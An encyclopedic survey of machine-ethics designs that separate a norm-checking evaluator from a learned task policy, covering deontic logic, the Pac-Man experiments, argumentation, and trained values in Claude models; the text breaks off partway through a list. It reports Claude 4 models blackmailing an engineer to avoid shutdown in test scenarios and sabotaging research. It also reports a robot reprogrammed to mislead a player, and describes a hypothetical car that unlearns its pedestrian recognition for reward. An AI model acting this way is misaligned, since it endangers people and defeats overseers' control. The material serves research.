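# Machine-ethics architectures that separate ethical evaluation from task learning

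## What an agent with a separate ethics component consists of

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how autonomous systems can behave acceptably towards people and other machines. One family of designs splits an artificial agent (such as a robot, a driverless taxi or a game-playing program) into parts. One part learns the agent's task, and another judges whether the agent's conduct is acceptable, using norms kept in a separate store.

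The separation of ethics from task learning grew out of two older approaches. Top-down designs start from principles that people write by hand, usually in a formal logic. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, note that such methods long dominated the field. Bottom-up designs let behaviour emerge from examples or from trial and error. According to Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, people can read and verify hand-written rules but must get them right in advance for every situation, whereas learned behaviour adapts but is hard to inspect. In hybrid designs, which combine the two, people typically supply the norms and the machine learns the task.

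### Learning a task from rewards

The learning part usually works by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things out and adjusts to the numerical rewards that follow. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the example of a driverless taxi in a city street. The speed limit is 50 km/h, a customer is waiting close by, and there is a parking spot nearby. The taxi can stop on the road to let the customer in, or drive to the parking spot at 30, 50 or 70 km/h. It earns 100 points for picking up the customer and loses one point for every time step the customer waits.

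A *state* is the situation as the taxi perceives it, including its position, its speed and the kind of road. An *action* is stopping or driving at a given speed. A *policy* assigns an action to every state, and learning means finding the policy that yields the most reward in the long run. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

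Since an action can pay off much later, many learners estimate a *Q-function*. Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. After each step the learner corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the agent's new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate that limits how far one experience can move the estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 50, the reward is −1, the best value in the next state is 70, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The reward plus the discounted next value is −1 + 63 = 62, so the estimate rises by a tenth of the gap, from 50 to 51.2. The agent stores its estimates in a table, or approximates them with a neural network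 if the world is too large for a table.

In Alcaraz's example, the final estimates are 100 for stopping on the road, 80 for driving at 70 km/h, 60 for driving at 50 km/h and 40 for driving at 30 km/h, so a taxi that chooses the action with the highest estimate stops on the road.

Those figures do not take traffic law into account. To apply it, the agent needs to know which legally relevant facts hold in each state. A *labelled* MDP provides these facts by attaching to each state a set of true propositions, such as "on the road", "in a city" or "parking within 40 metres". *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) acknowledges that assuming ready-made labels is a strong assumption in many real-world problems, and suggests that another technique, such as object detection from images, could provide them. A wrong label then leads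 to a wrong judgement, even if the norms are good.

### Norms, exceptions and violations

A *regulative norm* obliges, forbids or permits something, possibly under a condition. Deontic logic, the logic of such statements, writes O for obligation, F for prohibition and P for permission, so F(stop | on road) means "it is forbidden to stop when on the road". Forbidding something is equivalent to obliging its opposite. An action is weakly permitted when no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted when a norm explicitly allows it as an exception to a prohibition.

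A *constitutive norm* has the form "this counts as that". In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the manager. Machines need these norms because regulative norms use words like "steal" or "harm", while sensors measure positions and speeds.

Exceptions can themselves have exceptions. In the taxi example, the prohibition on stopping applies as soon as the taxi is on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis must make short stops to let customers in and out, and this argument makes the prohibition a *defeated norm*. Law enforcement counters that the taxi doesn't need the exception when a parking spot is nearby. This counter-argument removes the exception and puts the prohibition back in force.

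Alcaraz therefore separates two notions that other writers often treat as one. An agent fails to comply with a norm whenever it does what the norm forbids, even if an exception applies. It commits a *violation* only if no exception has defeated the norm. For example, a taxi that stops on the road to pick someone up fails to comply with a norm against stopping there, but it commits a violation only if there is a parking spot nearby. On a rival reading, the original norm stays in force and even an excused breach counts against the agent. A learner that trains on a count of violations will learn different behaviour under each reading. Counting only true violations also allows *norm avoidance*, in which an agent brings about the exception in order to do the forbidden thing.

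### Vegan Pac-Man

Many experiments in this field use a version of the arcade game Pac-Man that goes back to Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. Pac-Man moves through a maze and eats food pellets. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, describe the scoring. The player gains 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point for every move. Two ghosts move at random and can eat Pac-Man. Eating a "power pellet" makes the ghosts scared for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" version adds one norm, which forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts.

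The norm against eating ghosts lowers the highest possible score in the 2022 maze, which has 97 pellets, from 2170 to 1370. An agent trained only to score points ate an average of 1.74 ghosts per game.

Even this one norm needs constitutive norms to connect it to the game, since Pac-Man has no action called "eat a ghost". It can only move north, south, east or west, or stop. Neufeld and colleagues therefore add norms such as "moving north counts as eating the ghost", which hold when the ghost is scared and within reach of the cell to the north. If Pac-Man is at (2, 3) and a scared ghost is at (2, 5), both could move into (2, 4), so the norm forbids moving north, although the ghost may well go elsewhere. They deliberately treat any move that could reasonably lead to a violation as a violation.

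Later work varies the norm. In the "vegetarian" game, only one colour of ghost is off limits: blue in the 2022 experiments, orange in Neufeld and colleagues' 2026 paper. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) replaces the ban with a duty of benevolence and a constitutive norm by which eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The resulting behaviour is the same as under the vegan norm, but the reasoning uses more abstract concepts.

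The 2026 experiments add two harder kinds of norm. One is an obligation with a deadline. Pac-Man must eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, which directly conflicts with the vegan norm. The other is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which applies only after a violation. In this case, Pac-Man must give up a turn after eating a ghost.

The game is a weak test of ethics, since hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to eat a cartoon ghost. The experiments measure whether an agent follows a stated norm when breaking it would earn a higher reward. A shared test still has some value. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed the literature and found that research teams rarely used the same test settings and generally compared their agents with agents that had no ethics at all. But the mazes also differ between papers (the 2026 one has 55 pellets and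 a maximum score of 1795), so their raw scores are not directly comparable.

### The three parts and what passes between them

The *task policy* is the learned mapping from situations to actions that serves the assigned goal. The *norm store* is the explicit collection of rules, arguments or reasons. The *ethics evaluator* uses the store to evaluate an action or an outcome and outputs a *verdict*.

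The 2022 Pac-Man agent shows the traffic between them at its simplest. At every step of the game:

1. The agent sends the evaluator its own position, the ghosts' positions, whether the ghosts are scared, and the moves available.
2. A translator turns this message into logical facts. A second translator fetches the norms, and generates only those constitutive norms that matter in the present position.
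3. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical rules, works out which moves the norms forbid.
4. The evaluator strikes those moves off the list and hands the rest to the task policy, which picks the one with the highest Q-value.

The ethical evaluator and the learned policy share little information. The evaluator has no access to the Q-values, and the policy receives a shortened list of actions, without the reasons for the omissions. The researchers can therefore replace the norm base without changing what the agent has learned.

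Verdicts can take other forms. Alcaraz's evaluator checks the state an action leads to and returns, for each norm, −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In AJAR, an earlier framework by Alcaraz and colleagues, each judge weighs arguments for and against the agent's conduct and converts the result into a number, such as the share of accepted arguments that support the conduct.

The exchange is harder with more capable agents, because norms and actions are described at different levels. A language model acting as a therapist produces one token, or fragment of text, at a time, but the relevant norms concern things like protecting confidentiality or assessing the risk of self-harm. In GRACE, the architecture that Jahn and colleagues propose, the moral module therefore specifies permitted *types* of action. A decision-making module, which contains the original agent, then looks for concrete steps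 that fit one of those types, and a third module, the guard, checks that they do. Deciding whether a concrete step fits a type is itself difficult, particularly when the outcome is uncertain.

Obligations raise a further difficulty because they can require actions that the task policy never learned, whereas prohibitions only remove options. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) imagines a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge with people on it, some of whom may fall into the water. A rule against pushing anyone off can be enforced by limiting the robot's movements, but a duty to rescue anyone who is drowning requires the robot to interrupt its delivery. The design therefore includes a separately trained component for rescues that the evaluator can call on.

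The three parts are not always so distinct. Noothigattu and colleagues' agent learns the ban on eating ghosts from demonstrations of compliant play. It has one policy for scoring points and another for obeying the ban, but no written norm to consult.

### Where a verdict takes effect

A verdict can act at three points, and the choice shapes much of what an agent can and cannot do.

An ethics component that acts just before the agent carries out an action is a *run-time filter*. Examples include the ethical governor, an early design for military robots, and the 2022 Pac-Man agent. The Pac-Man agent filters the options before the policy chooses, while GRACE's guard checks the choice afterwards. Both leave the task policy unchanged, and a filter that considers one step at a time may intervene too late. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes how two scared ghosts can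 corner Pac-Man so that every move means eating one of them. Pac-Man could have avoided this state, called a *dead end*, only by making a different move earlier.

A verdict can also act during training, as a signal from which the agent learns. The agent can then pick up the habit of steering clear of trouble several steps ahead. One way is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, as Neufeld and colleagues do in their 2026 experiments. Alcaraz keeps the two apart and has the taxi learn a second Q-function, which estimates future violations instead of future reward:

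| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations (as a negative number) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The taxi first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, which leaves driving at 30 or 50 km/h. It then picks the more rewarding of the two and drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h. This is *lexicographic selection*, in which the second criterion only breaks ties on the first. The norms can also change during learning, as in RAWL·E, where they emerge among the agents.

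The third place is inside a planner, which works out a whole course of action before the agent acts. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) frames the problem as constrained maximisation, which means finding the policy with the most utility among all those that satisfy the norms. In a looser arrangement, a separate planner and evaluator take turns. In the "ethical layer" of Bremner, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, described in the thesis chapter *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, a planning module proposes sequences of actions, and an ethical decision module evaluates them, blocks the unethical ones and requests new plans if necessary.

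An agent can use the same evaluator at more than one of these points. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses one norm-checking component for feedback during training and as a filter during play.

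## Arguments for and against keeping ethics apart from task learning

A designer could train a single policy both to do its task and to behave well, without a separate evaluator. Jahn and colleagues call this "flattening" and argue systematically against it in their paper on GRACE.

### The flattening problem

They describe an agent as a loop. At each time step t, the agent updates its internal state b using a new observation o, and its policy π then picks an action a:

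b_t = u(b_{t−1}, o_t)

a_t = π(b_t)

If designers train π to pursue a goal and respect norms at once, π also has to settle any conflict between the two. In a deep neural network, nobody can point to the place where it does so. Jahn and colleagues list four consequences:

- Opacity: people cannot find out the grounds for a decision.
- Brittleness: norms that exist only implicitly in π tend to fail in unfamiliar situations.
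- No point of contest: the people whom a decision affects have no stated norm to challenge or correct.
- No separable part to verify: safety checks have to cover the whole policy, which Jahn and colleagues consider intractable.

The argument for separation is that merged policies have these defects and an explicit evaluator avoids them, so designers should keep ethical evaluation apart from task learning. The second premise is the weak one, because GRACE's modules, run in sequence, also form a function from the agent's observations and memory to its actions, like a merged policy. GRACE differs in that people can read the stage that handles norms, so the benefits are limited to what that stage covers.

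In one of the paper's examples, a patient tells an AI therapist about a plan to go to the park and self-harm, and asks it not to intervene. The norm store contains a norm to report foreseeable harm and a norm to follow the patient's wishes, with no priority between them. The moral module therefore permits either course, which leaves the gravest decision in the example to the opaque neural decision-making module. A human adviser could add the missing priority later.

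The four complaints also differ in kind. A written norm gives people something to contest by design, provided that somebody has the power to change it. A small logical component is also most likely easier to inspect and verify than a neural network. But verifying the component does not verify the agent's conduct, which also depends on the guard's check of each concrete step. Jahn and colleagues accept that this check will in some settings be "probabilistic at best".

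Claims about brittleness have to be tested empirically. The GRACE paper illustrates the architecture with scenarios and mentions two proof-of-concept implementations. It leaves the decisive measurements to later work, including how reliably the agent follows its norms, how much task performance it loses, and how well it incorporates advice from real overseers.

Jahn and colleagues also have a philosophical argument, which doesn't depend on any of this:

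1. An agent faces several kinds of "ought", such as instrumental, prudential, moral and legal ones.
2. No single decision procedure can straightforwardly unify them.
3. Training one policy on one target unifies them anyway.
4. So a flattened policy misrepresents the decision, and agents should decide in layers.

This argument is conceptual, and no experiment with robots or games could settle it. However, a layered agent must still choose one action. If it first rules out forbidden actions and then picks the most useful of the rest, it has ranked the moral "ought" above the instrumental one. That ranking may be right, but anyone who accepts the second premise should ask what justifies it.

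### Points and wrongs have no common unit

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, object to the simplest way of making a system ethical, which is to edit its objective function, for example by subtracting points for bad conduct. They argue that small edits can have large and unpredictable effects, and that combining the task and the ethics in one number leads to "incommensurable conversions", because nothing fixes how many points a wrong is worth.

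The driverless taxi from Alcaraz's example shows how a penalty can stop working when task rewards change. Stopping illegally on the road is worth 100 points, and driving to the parking spot at a legal 50 km/h is worth 60. A penalty of 50 points per violation reduces the value of stopping to 50, so the taxi drives to the parking spot. But if the company doubles all the task rewards, stopping is worth 200 − 50 = 150 and parking is worth 120, so the taxi stops on the road again, even though the law and the penalty haven't changed.

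Svegliato and colleagues instead make a moral principle a constraint on the task:

maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

Here V^π is the value of policy π for the task, and ρ(π) is true if the policy is moral and false otherwise. Since the task value contains no ethical penalties, a developer can also calculate how much the moral requirement reduces it. This "price of morality" is the largest difference in value, over all states, between the best policy overall and the best moral policy.

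The argument is weaker than it might seem, because a large enough penalty always produces the same conduct as the constraint in a world with finitely many states and actions where the agent can avoid violations altogether. For the taxi, any penalty above 40 works at the old rewards and any penalty above 80 works at the new ones. So a single objective can produce acceptable conduct, but only while someone keeps the penalty large enough for the current rewards.

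The problem of units can also recur inside the ethics component. One theory that Svegliato and colleagues formalise holds that people have several basic duties, which can conflict. Their version adds up a number for each duty and requires the total to stay below a threshold. The designer therefore doesn't have to convert duties into fares, but still has to measure the duties on a common scale.

The claim about unpredictable effects is empirical, and there is some evidence for it. In a user study, planning and robotics experts made fewer errors and took less time with the separated method than when they modified the decision-making model directly. This finding is about developers, and it would matter even if the philosophical point about units were wrong.

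### Changing the norms without retraining

Neufeld and colleagues give a more practical reason for separation, which is that norms differ between places and change over time. Developers can simply edit a separate norm base when the norms change, whereas they have to retrain a policy from scratch if it learned its norms during training.

Their 2022 experiments, which tested eight norm bases on Pac-Man, support the second half of this argument. When they added the ban on eating ghosts to an agent that had learned only to score points, it went from eating 1.74 ghosts per game to about 0.04, and it still won about 91% of its games. Noothigattu and colleagues, who trained the ban into their agent, had reported 0.03 ghosts per game. Separation therefore achieved about the same compliance without training the agent on the ban.

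How much that saving matters depends on the system. Developers of large language models rarely retrain from scratch, because they can fine-tune an existing model with a short course of further training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to develop such training against ten kinds of misconduct, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. When retraining takes this little computation, the question is whether the new values hold outside the training examples.

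### The dark side of an explicit ethics component

If people can easily edit an agent's ethics, they can also make it worse. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two humanoid robots, each 60 cm tall, in a version of the shell game. One robot stood in for a human player, who had to walk to one of two spots on the floor without knowing which one won. The other robot was an assistant that had the answer. It carried an "ethical layer", which went through three steps about once a second:

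1. It listed five options: do nothing, walk to the left or right spot, or point to the left or right spot.
2. It predicted where each option would leave both robots. To do so it extended the player's present direction of movement, and assumed that the player would follow any pointing.
3. It scored the predicted outcomes and enforced the best option, if the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

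The score for each robot was

q = 1 / (1 + e^{−10(d − 0.25)})

where d is the distance between that robot's final position and the wrong spot. Ending up on the wrong spot (d = 0) gives a score of about 0.08, and a distance of 1 gives more than 0.99. The ethical assistant used only the player's score. When the player headed for the wrong spot, the assistant waved and pointed to the right one; otherwise it left the player alone.

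Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of code that determined whose score counted. When the assistant used its own score, it walked to the winning spot itself, whatever the player did. When it used the negative of the player's score, it pointed the player away from the winning spot, and did nothing if the player was already heading the wrong way.

In "The Dark Side of Ethical Robots", Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build, because both need the same ability to predict what people will do and what they want. They consider making robots authenticate their ethical rules with a secure server, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They think preventing misuse requires law and regulation.

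The experiment is tiny, and its "human" was a robot programmed to follow advice, but one working example is enough to support the claim that such a change is possible. A store of written norms is open to the same kind of change. If someone replaced Pac-Man's ban on eating ghosts with a duty to eat them, the filter would enforce the duty in the same way. Neufeld and colleagues count easy editing in favour of separation, but it is a strength only if the right people control the edits. It's less clear that the experiment favours merging ethics with the task, since anyone who can retrain a merged policy can also give it bad values.

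### Descriptions and moral perception

An evaluator's judgement depends on the accuracy of the description it receives. In Pac-Man, the evaluator gets exact coordinates, but Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence will matter more in other settings. A car, for example, has to identify pedestrians from camera images.

In *The “big red button” is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz describe how learning could make this worse. Suppose an autonomous car slows down whenever it recognises pedestrians waiting at an intersection, and keeps learning while it drives. Because it arrives sooner when it fails to recognise them, it might "unlearn" its pedestrian classifier. The safety rule would remain stored unchanged, but the car would no longer recognise the pedestrians it applies to.

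This is a thought experiment, and it works only if the reward for the task can alter the classifier. A designer could prevent that by freezing the classifier or training it separately. Arnold and Scheutz argue more broadly that designers should integrate ethical checks deeply into the whole architecture, so that learning cannot distort them without outside oversight. They still want explicit principles, but they object to adding ethics on at the end.

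Accurate sensors don't fully remove the difficulty. Jahn and colleagues borrow the philosopher Donald Davidson's observation that the same movement can be described as "moving one's finger", "pulling the trigger" or "committing murder". Some moral philosophers hold that finding the right description is a large part of moral judgement. In John McDowell's account of virtue, a kind person perceives what a situation calls for, and no set of rules written in advance could replace that sensitivity. Moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy add that the same consideration can count in favour of one act and against another. For example, the pleasure an act gives someone is usually a reason in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse.

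Applied to machines, the objection runs as follows:

1. Judging well requires noticing which features of a situation matter.
2. Nobody can list all such features in advance, because what matters depends on the whole situation.
3. A separate evaluator receives a description in a vocabulary that somebody fixed in advance.
4. So it will sometimes miss what matters.

Jahn and colleagues reject the view behind the second premise. They think that what counts as a reason typically stays the same across contexts, and that a new setting only adds exceptions. Harm, for example, is a reason against an action in both therapy and transport. This is their main disagreement with the particularists, and it is mostly conceptual. The third premise describes many current designs, but it would not apply to an evaluator that learned its own categories from raw observations. The objection is therefore stronger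 against fixed vocabularies than against separating ethics from task learning.

A similar objection comes from virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character instead of rules or outcomes. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) argues for building moral machines in a way that gives the actor's dispositions priority over particular judgements and actions. *Machine Ethics* (2020) warns that designers who ignore this tradition may leave ethical measures out of policy learning. This is a fair criticism of a run-time filter, but a weaker one of a separate evaluator that gives the learner its verdicts during training.

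*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) explains that virtue ethics appeals to people who work on machine learning because Aristotle's "practical wisdom" is a skill that an agent acquires through practice and experience. But the paper also finds virtue ethics hard to define in computational terms, because it rests on a deeply human picture of flourishing, reasoning and emotion. Even if moral skill has to come from experience, it need not come from the same training as the task. GRACE, for example, learns its norms from an adviser's comments on particular cases.

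### Training values into the model

The main rival approach keeps ethics and task learning in one policy and tries to give that policy good values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic does this with its Claude language models. In fictional dilemmas, the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Nearly all their safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it didn't carry over to settings where the model acts through software tools. Jahn and colleagues criticize this same brittleness.

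The researchers then tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the resulting models committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three tests that tempted them to do so.

| Further training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None of the kinds below | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations (30 million tokens) | 15% |
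| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a person who faces a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger, although they looked much less like the tests. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's "constitution", a document that describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate rose to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

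Training on cases similar to the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit. Brittleness thus depends heavily on how developers train the values and does not simply follow from having one policy.

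Findings differ on how well alignment training generalises. The training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents developed also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Lindsey (2026), writing in December for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings can both be right, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks already measure, and character is a much broader target. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do catastrophic harm.

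The other complaints about flattening are harder to address with this approach. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. A constitution gives the public a text to argue about, and that text can influence a model's values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification they had read about beforehand. But editing the text changes nothing until the developer retrains the model, and nobody can trace a given decision to a particular passage. Trained values are also vulnerable to the kind of tampering that Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated. Kutasov and colleagues found that a short instruction to pursue goals at any cost made misconduct more frequent.

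Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Jahn and colleagues compare a model with trained values to a model under a separate evaluator on the same unfamiliar cases. Such a comparison would test the brittleness claim directly. It could also include an agent with both, since GRACE can enclose almost any kind of agent, including one that has already learned good values.

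## Verdicts derived from stored rules and from stakeholders' arguments

A norm store holds general statements, such as "Pac-Man must not eat ghosts", but the ethics evaluator has to judge a particular move or state. To apply the norms to that case, it needs a method of inference that can handle exceptions. Classical logic cannot do this easily because it is monotonic, so new information never cancels a conclusion that already follows. Reasoning with norms often requires such cancellation. For example, the taxi's exception lifts the ban on stopping, and a nearby parking spot restores it.

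There are two main ways to derive an ethical verdict. In the first, a theorem prover applies stored rules of different strengths. In the second, the evaluator works out which of the stakeholders' arguments survive attacks from the others.

### Deriving a ban in defeasible deontic logic

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote the norms of vegan Pac-Man in *defeasible deontic logic*. "Defeasible" means that later information can overturn a conclusion. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives the definitions. A theory in this logic contains facts, rules of three kinds, and priorities between rules:

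- A *strict rule* (→) has no exceptions. Whenever its conditions hold, so does its conclusion.
- A *defeasible rule* (⇒) supports its conclusion unless there is evidence to the contrary.
- A *defeater* (⇝) cannot establish anything. It can only stop other rules from establishing the opposite.
- A *priority*, written R1 > R2, means that R1 wins if both rules apply and they conflict.

The logic writes a ban on eating as O(not eat). To prove an obligation that is open to exceptions, the theorem prover goes through three steps:

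1. It finds a strict or defeasible rule for the obligation whose conditions all hold.
2. It collects every rule for the opposite, including defeaters.
3. It checks that each opposing rule fails, either because one of its conditions doesn't hold or because a stronger rule overrides it.

If a single opposing rule survives the third step, the proof fails.

Take the position from the earlier example, with Pac-Man at (2, 3) and a scared ghost at (2, 5). Three rules matter:

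- R1: Pac-Man at (2, 3), ghost at (2, 5) → ghost within reach to the north
- R2: ⇒ O(not eat the ghost)
- R3: ghost scared, ghost within reach to the north, O(not eat the ghost) ⇒ O(not move north)

R1 is a strict rule and its conditions are facts, so the ghost is within reach to the north. R2 has no conditions and nothing conflicts with it, so eating the ghost is forbidden. All three conditions of R3 now hold, so moving north is also forbidden.

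R3 expresses the constitutive norm "moving north counts as eating the ghost" in the logic. It extends the ban on the abstract act of eating the ghost to the concrete move north.

Now suppose that Pac-Man may eat orange ghosts, and that this ghost is orange. The exception is a defeater:

- R4: ghost orange ⇝ O(eat the ghost)

R2 still supports the ban, but R4 opposes it and no stronger rule overrides R4, so the prover can no longer derive O(not eat the ghost). R3 then lacks one of its conditions, so moving north is no longer forbidden. The logic represents a strong permission with a defeater, which can block a conclusion but cannot establish one, so Pac-Man does not acquire a duty to eat the ghost.

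Exceptions to exceptions work in the same way. Suppose the permission covers only one orange ghost per game:

- R5: ghost orange, Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost ⇒ O(not eat the ghost), with R5 > R4

After the first meal, R5 overrides R4 and the ban returns. Without the priority, R4 would block R5 just as it blocks R2. An author who adds a rule therefore also has to rank it against the rules it contradicts.

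For their "vegetarian" game, Neufeld and colleagues narrowed the ban to name only the blue ghost, instead of adding an exception for the orange one. Both methods give the same result with two ghosts, but if the game later gained a green ghost, only a general ban with an exception for orange ghosts would protect it. Neufeld and colleagues did make the original ban defeasible, in case they wanted to add conflicting norms later.

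One advantage of this logic is that the time needed to derive every conclusion grows only in proportion to the size of the theory, as Neufeld explains. Many other deontic logics are more expressive, but they require a lot of computation and few have a working theorem prover. Another advantage is that the proofs show which rules led to a verdict, such as R1, R2 and R3 when the evaluator forbade moving north.

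### Exceptions and duties that follow a breach

A norm store also has to distinguish an exception from a contrary-to-duty obligation, which says what to do after a violation. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* illustrates the difference with a well-known puzzle about a holiday cottage:

1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
3. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

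The third norm is an exception, so an owner by the sea who builds a fence has done nothing wrong. The second is a contrary-to-duty obligation. An inland owner with a white fence has broken one norm, and an inland owner with a green fence has broken two. If a programmer stored the second norm as an exception ("no fence, unless it is white"), the inland owner with the white fence would appear fully compliant, and an agent trained on those verdicts would learn to build white fences.

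The paper encodes such norms in *answer set programming* rather than defeasible logic. The solver generates every consistent combination of duties and actions, and keeps the combinations that break the least important constraints. Each constraint has a level and a weight, and higher levels take priority. For example, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but their child needs to go to hospital. Helping the child is at level 3 and dinner is at level 2, so the solver keeps the combination in which the parent helps the child and misses dinner. Weights add up within a level, so several small duties can together outweigh a large one at the same level.

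On the Pac-Man norms, this evaluator was faster than the one that used defeasible logic, averaging 6.7 seconds in the vegan game compared with 10.1. But it gives each duty a level and a weight, which makes every pair of duties comparable. In defeasible logic, an author can leave two duties unranked, and the prover then derives neither. Which is better depends on whether the people who write the norms have a ranking in mind. If they don't, the missing ranking may go unnoticed with a solver that always finds an optimum.

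### Which arguments survive

Formal argumentation is a way of reasoning from conflicting arguments. In the version that Alcaraz uses, which goes back to the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, each argument is a point in a diagram, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first argument attacks the second. The calculation does not use the content of the arguments.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if none of its members attacks another. A set *defends* an argument if its members attack all of that argument's attackers. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*, and an admissible set that includes every argument it defends is *complete*. The *grounded extension* is the smallest complete set, and it contains the arguments a cautious person should accept.

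In practice, the evaluator can find the grounded extension by repeating two steps:

1. Accept every argument whose attackers have all been rejected. At the start, this means every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.

The evaluator stops when nothing changes. Alcaraz gives an example with four arguments, in which b attacks a, c attacks b, and d attacks both a and c. Nothing attacks d, so the evaluator accepts it and rejects a and c. Only c attacked b, so the evaluator then accepts b too, and the grounded extension is {b, d}. Logicians say that d has *reinstated* b.

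Every diagram has exactly one grounded extension, which a program can compute quickly. But if two arguments attack each other and no other argument attacks either one, the procedure accepts neither. Other definitions produce a separate acceptable set for each way of resolving the conflict, but an evaluator then needs another rule to turn these sets into one verdict.

The procedure resembles a proof in defeasible logic, where one also looks for a supporting rule, then for counter-arguments, and then for replies to them. The practical difference is that defeasible logic requires someone to assemble a single theory and rank its conflicting rules, while an argumentation diagram can combine contributions from people who disagree.

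### Jiminy's three stages

Jiminy, an architecture by Liao and colleagues, uses argumentation to advise an artificial agent whose behaviour affects several stakeholders. One example is a smart home, whose stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. The stakeholders cannot confer on every decision, so Jiminy represents each of them by an *avatar*, a set of rules for building arguments on that stakeholder's behalf.

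Alcaraz describes a procedure with three stages, each of which Jiminy uses only if the previous one has failed to settle the matter:

1. It compares the arguments of the different stakeholders and computes which ones survive.
2. It combines the stakeholders' norms and knowledge into one system, and derives new arguments from the combination.
3. It applies rules that say which stakeholder takes precedence in the present context.

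Suppose the smart home detects the sound of a window breaking at night. The manufacturer's avatar argues for sending the recording to a security firm, and the legal avatar replies that doing so without the family's consent is illegal. If no avatar counters this argument, the question is settled at the first stage.

Jiminy still has to determine whether the home should call the police. The family's avatar contains the rule "call the police if there is a burglary", but no rule for recognising one. The manufacturer's avatar contains the rule "breaking glass while everyone is asleep counts as a burglary", but no rule about the police. Neither avatar can produce the argument for calling the police by itself, but the second stage produces it by combining their rules. Jiminy would move to the third stage only if the avatars were still deadlocked, and would then check, for example, whether the law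 outranks the family in an emergency.

The second stage is Jiminy's main advantage over a majority vote, in which stakeholders would judge the situation separately and one who knew something decisive could not change the others' verdicts. Jiminy also doesn't require anyone to merge the stakeholders' views into a consistent code beforehand, which would be a large task.

### From a stopped taxi to a verdict of −1

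Alcaraz's own architecture, π-NoCCHIO (March 2026), adapts Jiminy for an agent that learns by reinforcement. Its ethics evaluator, called the *judge*, evaluates the state that an action has led to, whereas Jiminy works out beforehand which actions are permitted. The stakeholders in π-NoCCHIO argue about whether a norm applies, one norm at a time, rather than about actions as in Jiminy. The norm itself appears in the diagram as an argument that other arguments can attack.

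For each norm, the judge goes through four steps:

1. It collects the arguments that each avatar can build from the facts and considers relevant to this norm.
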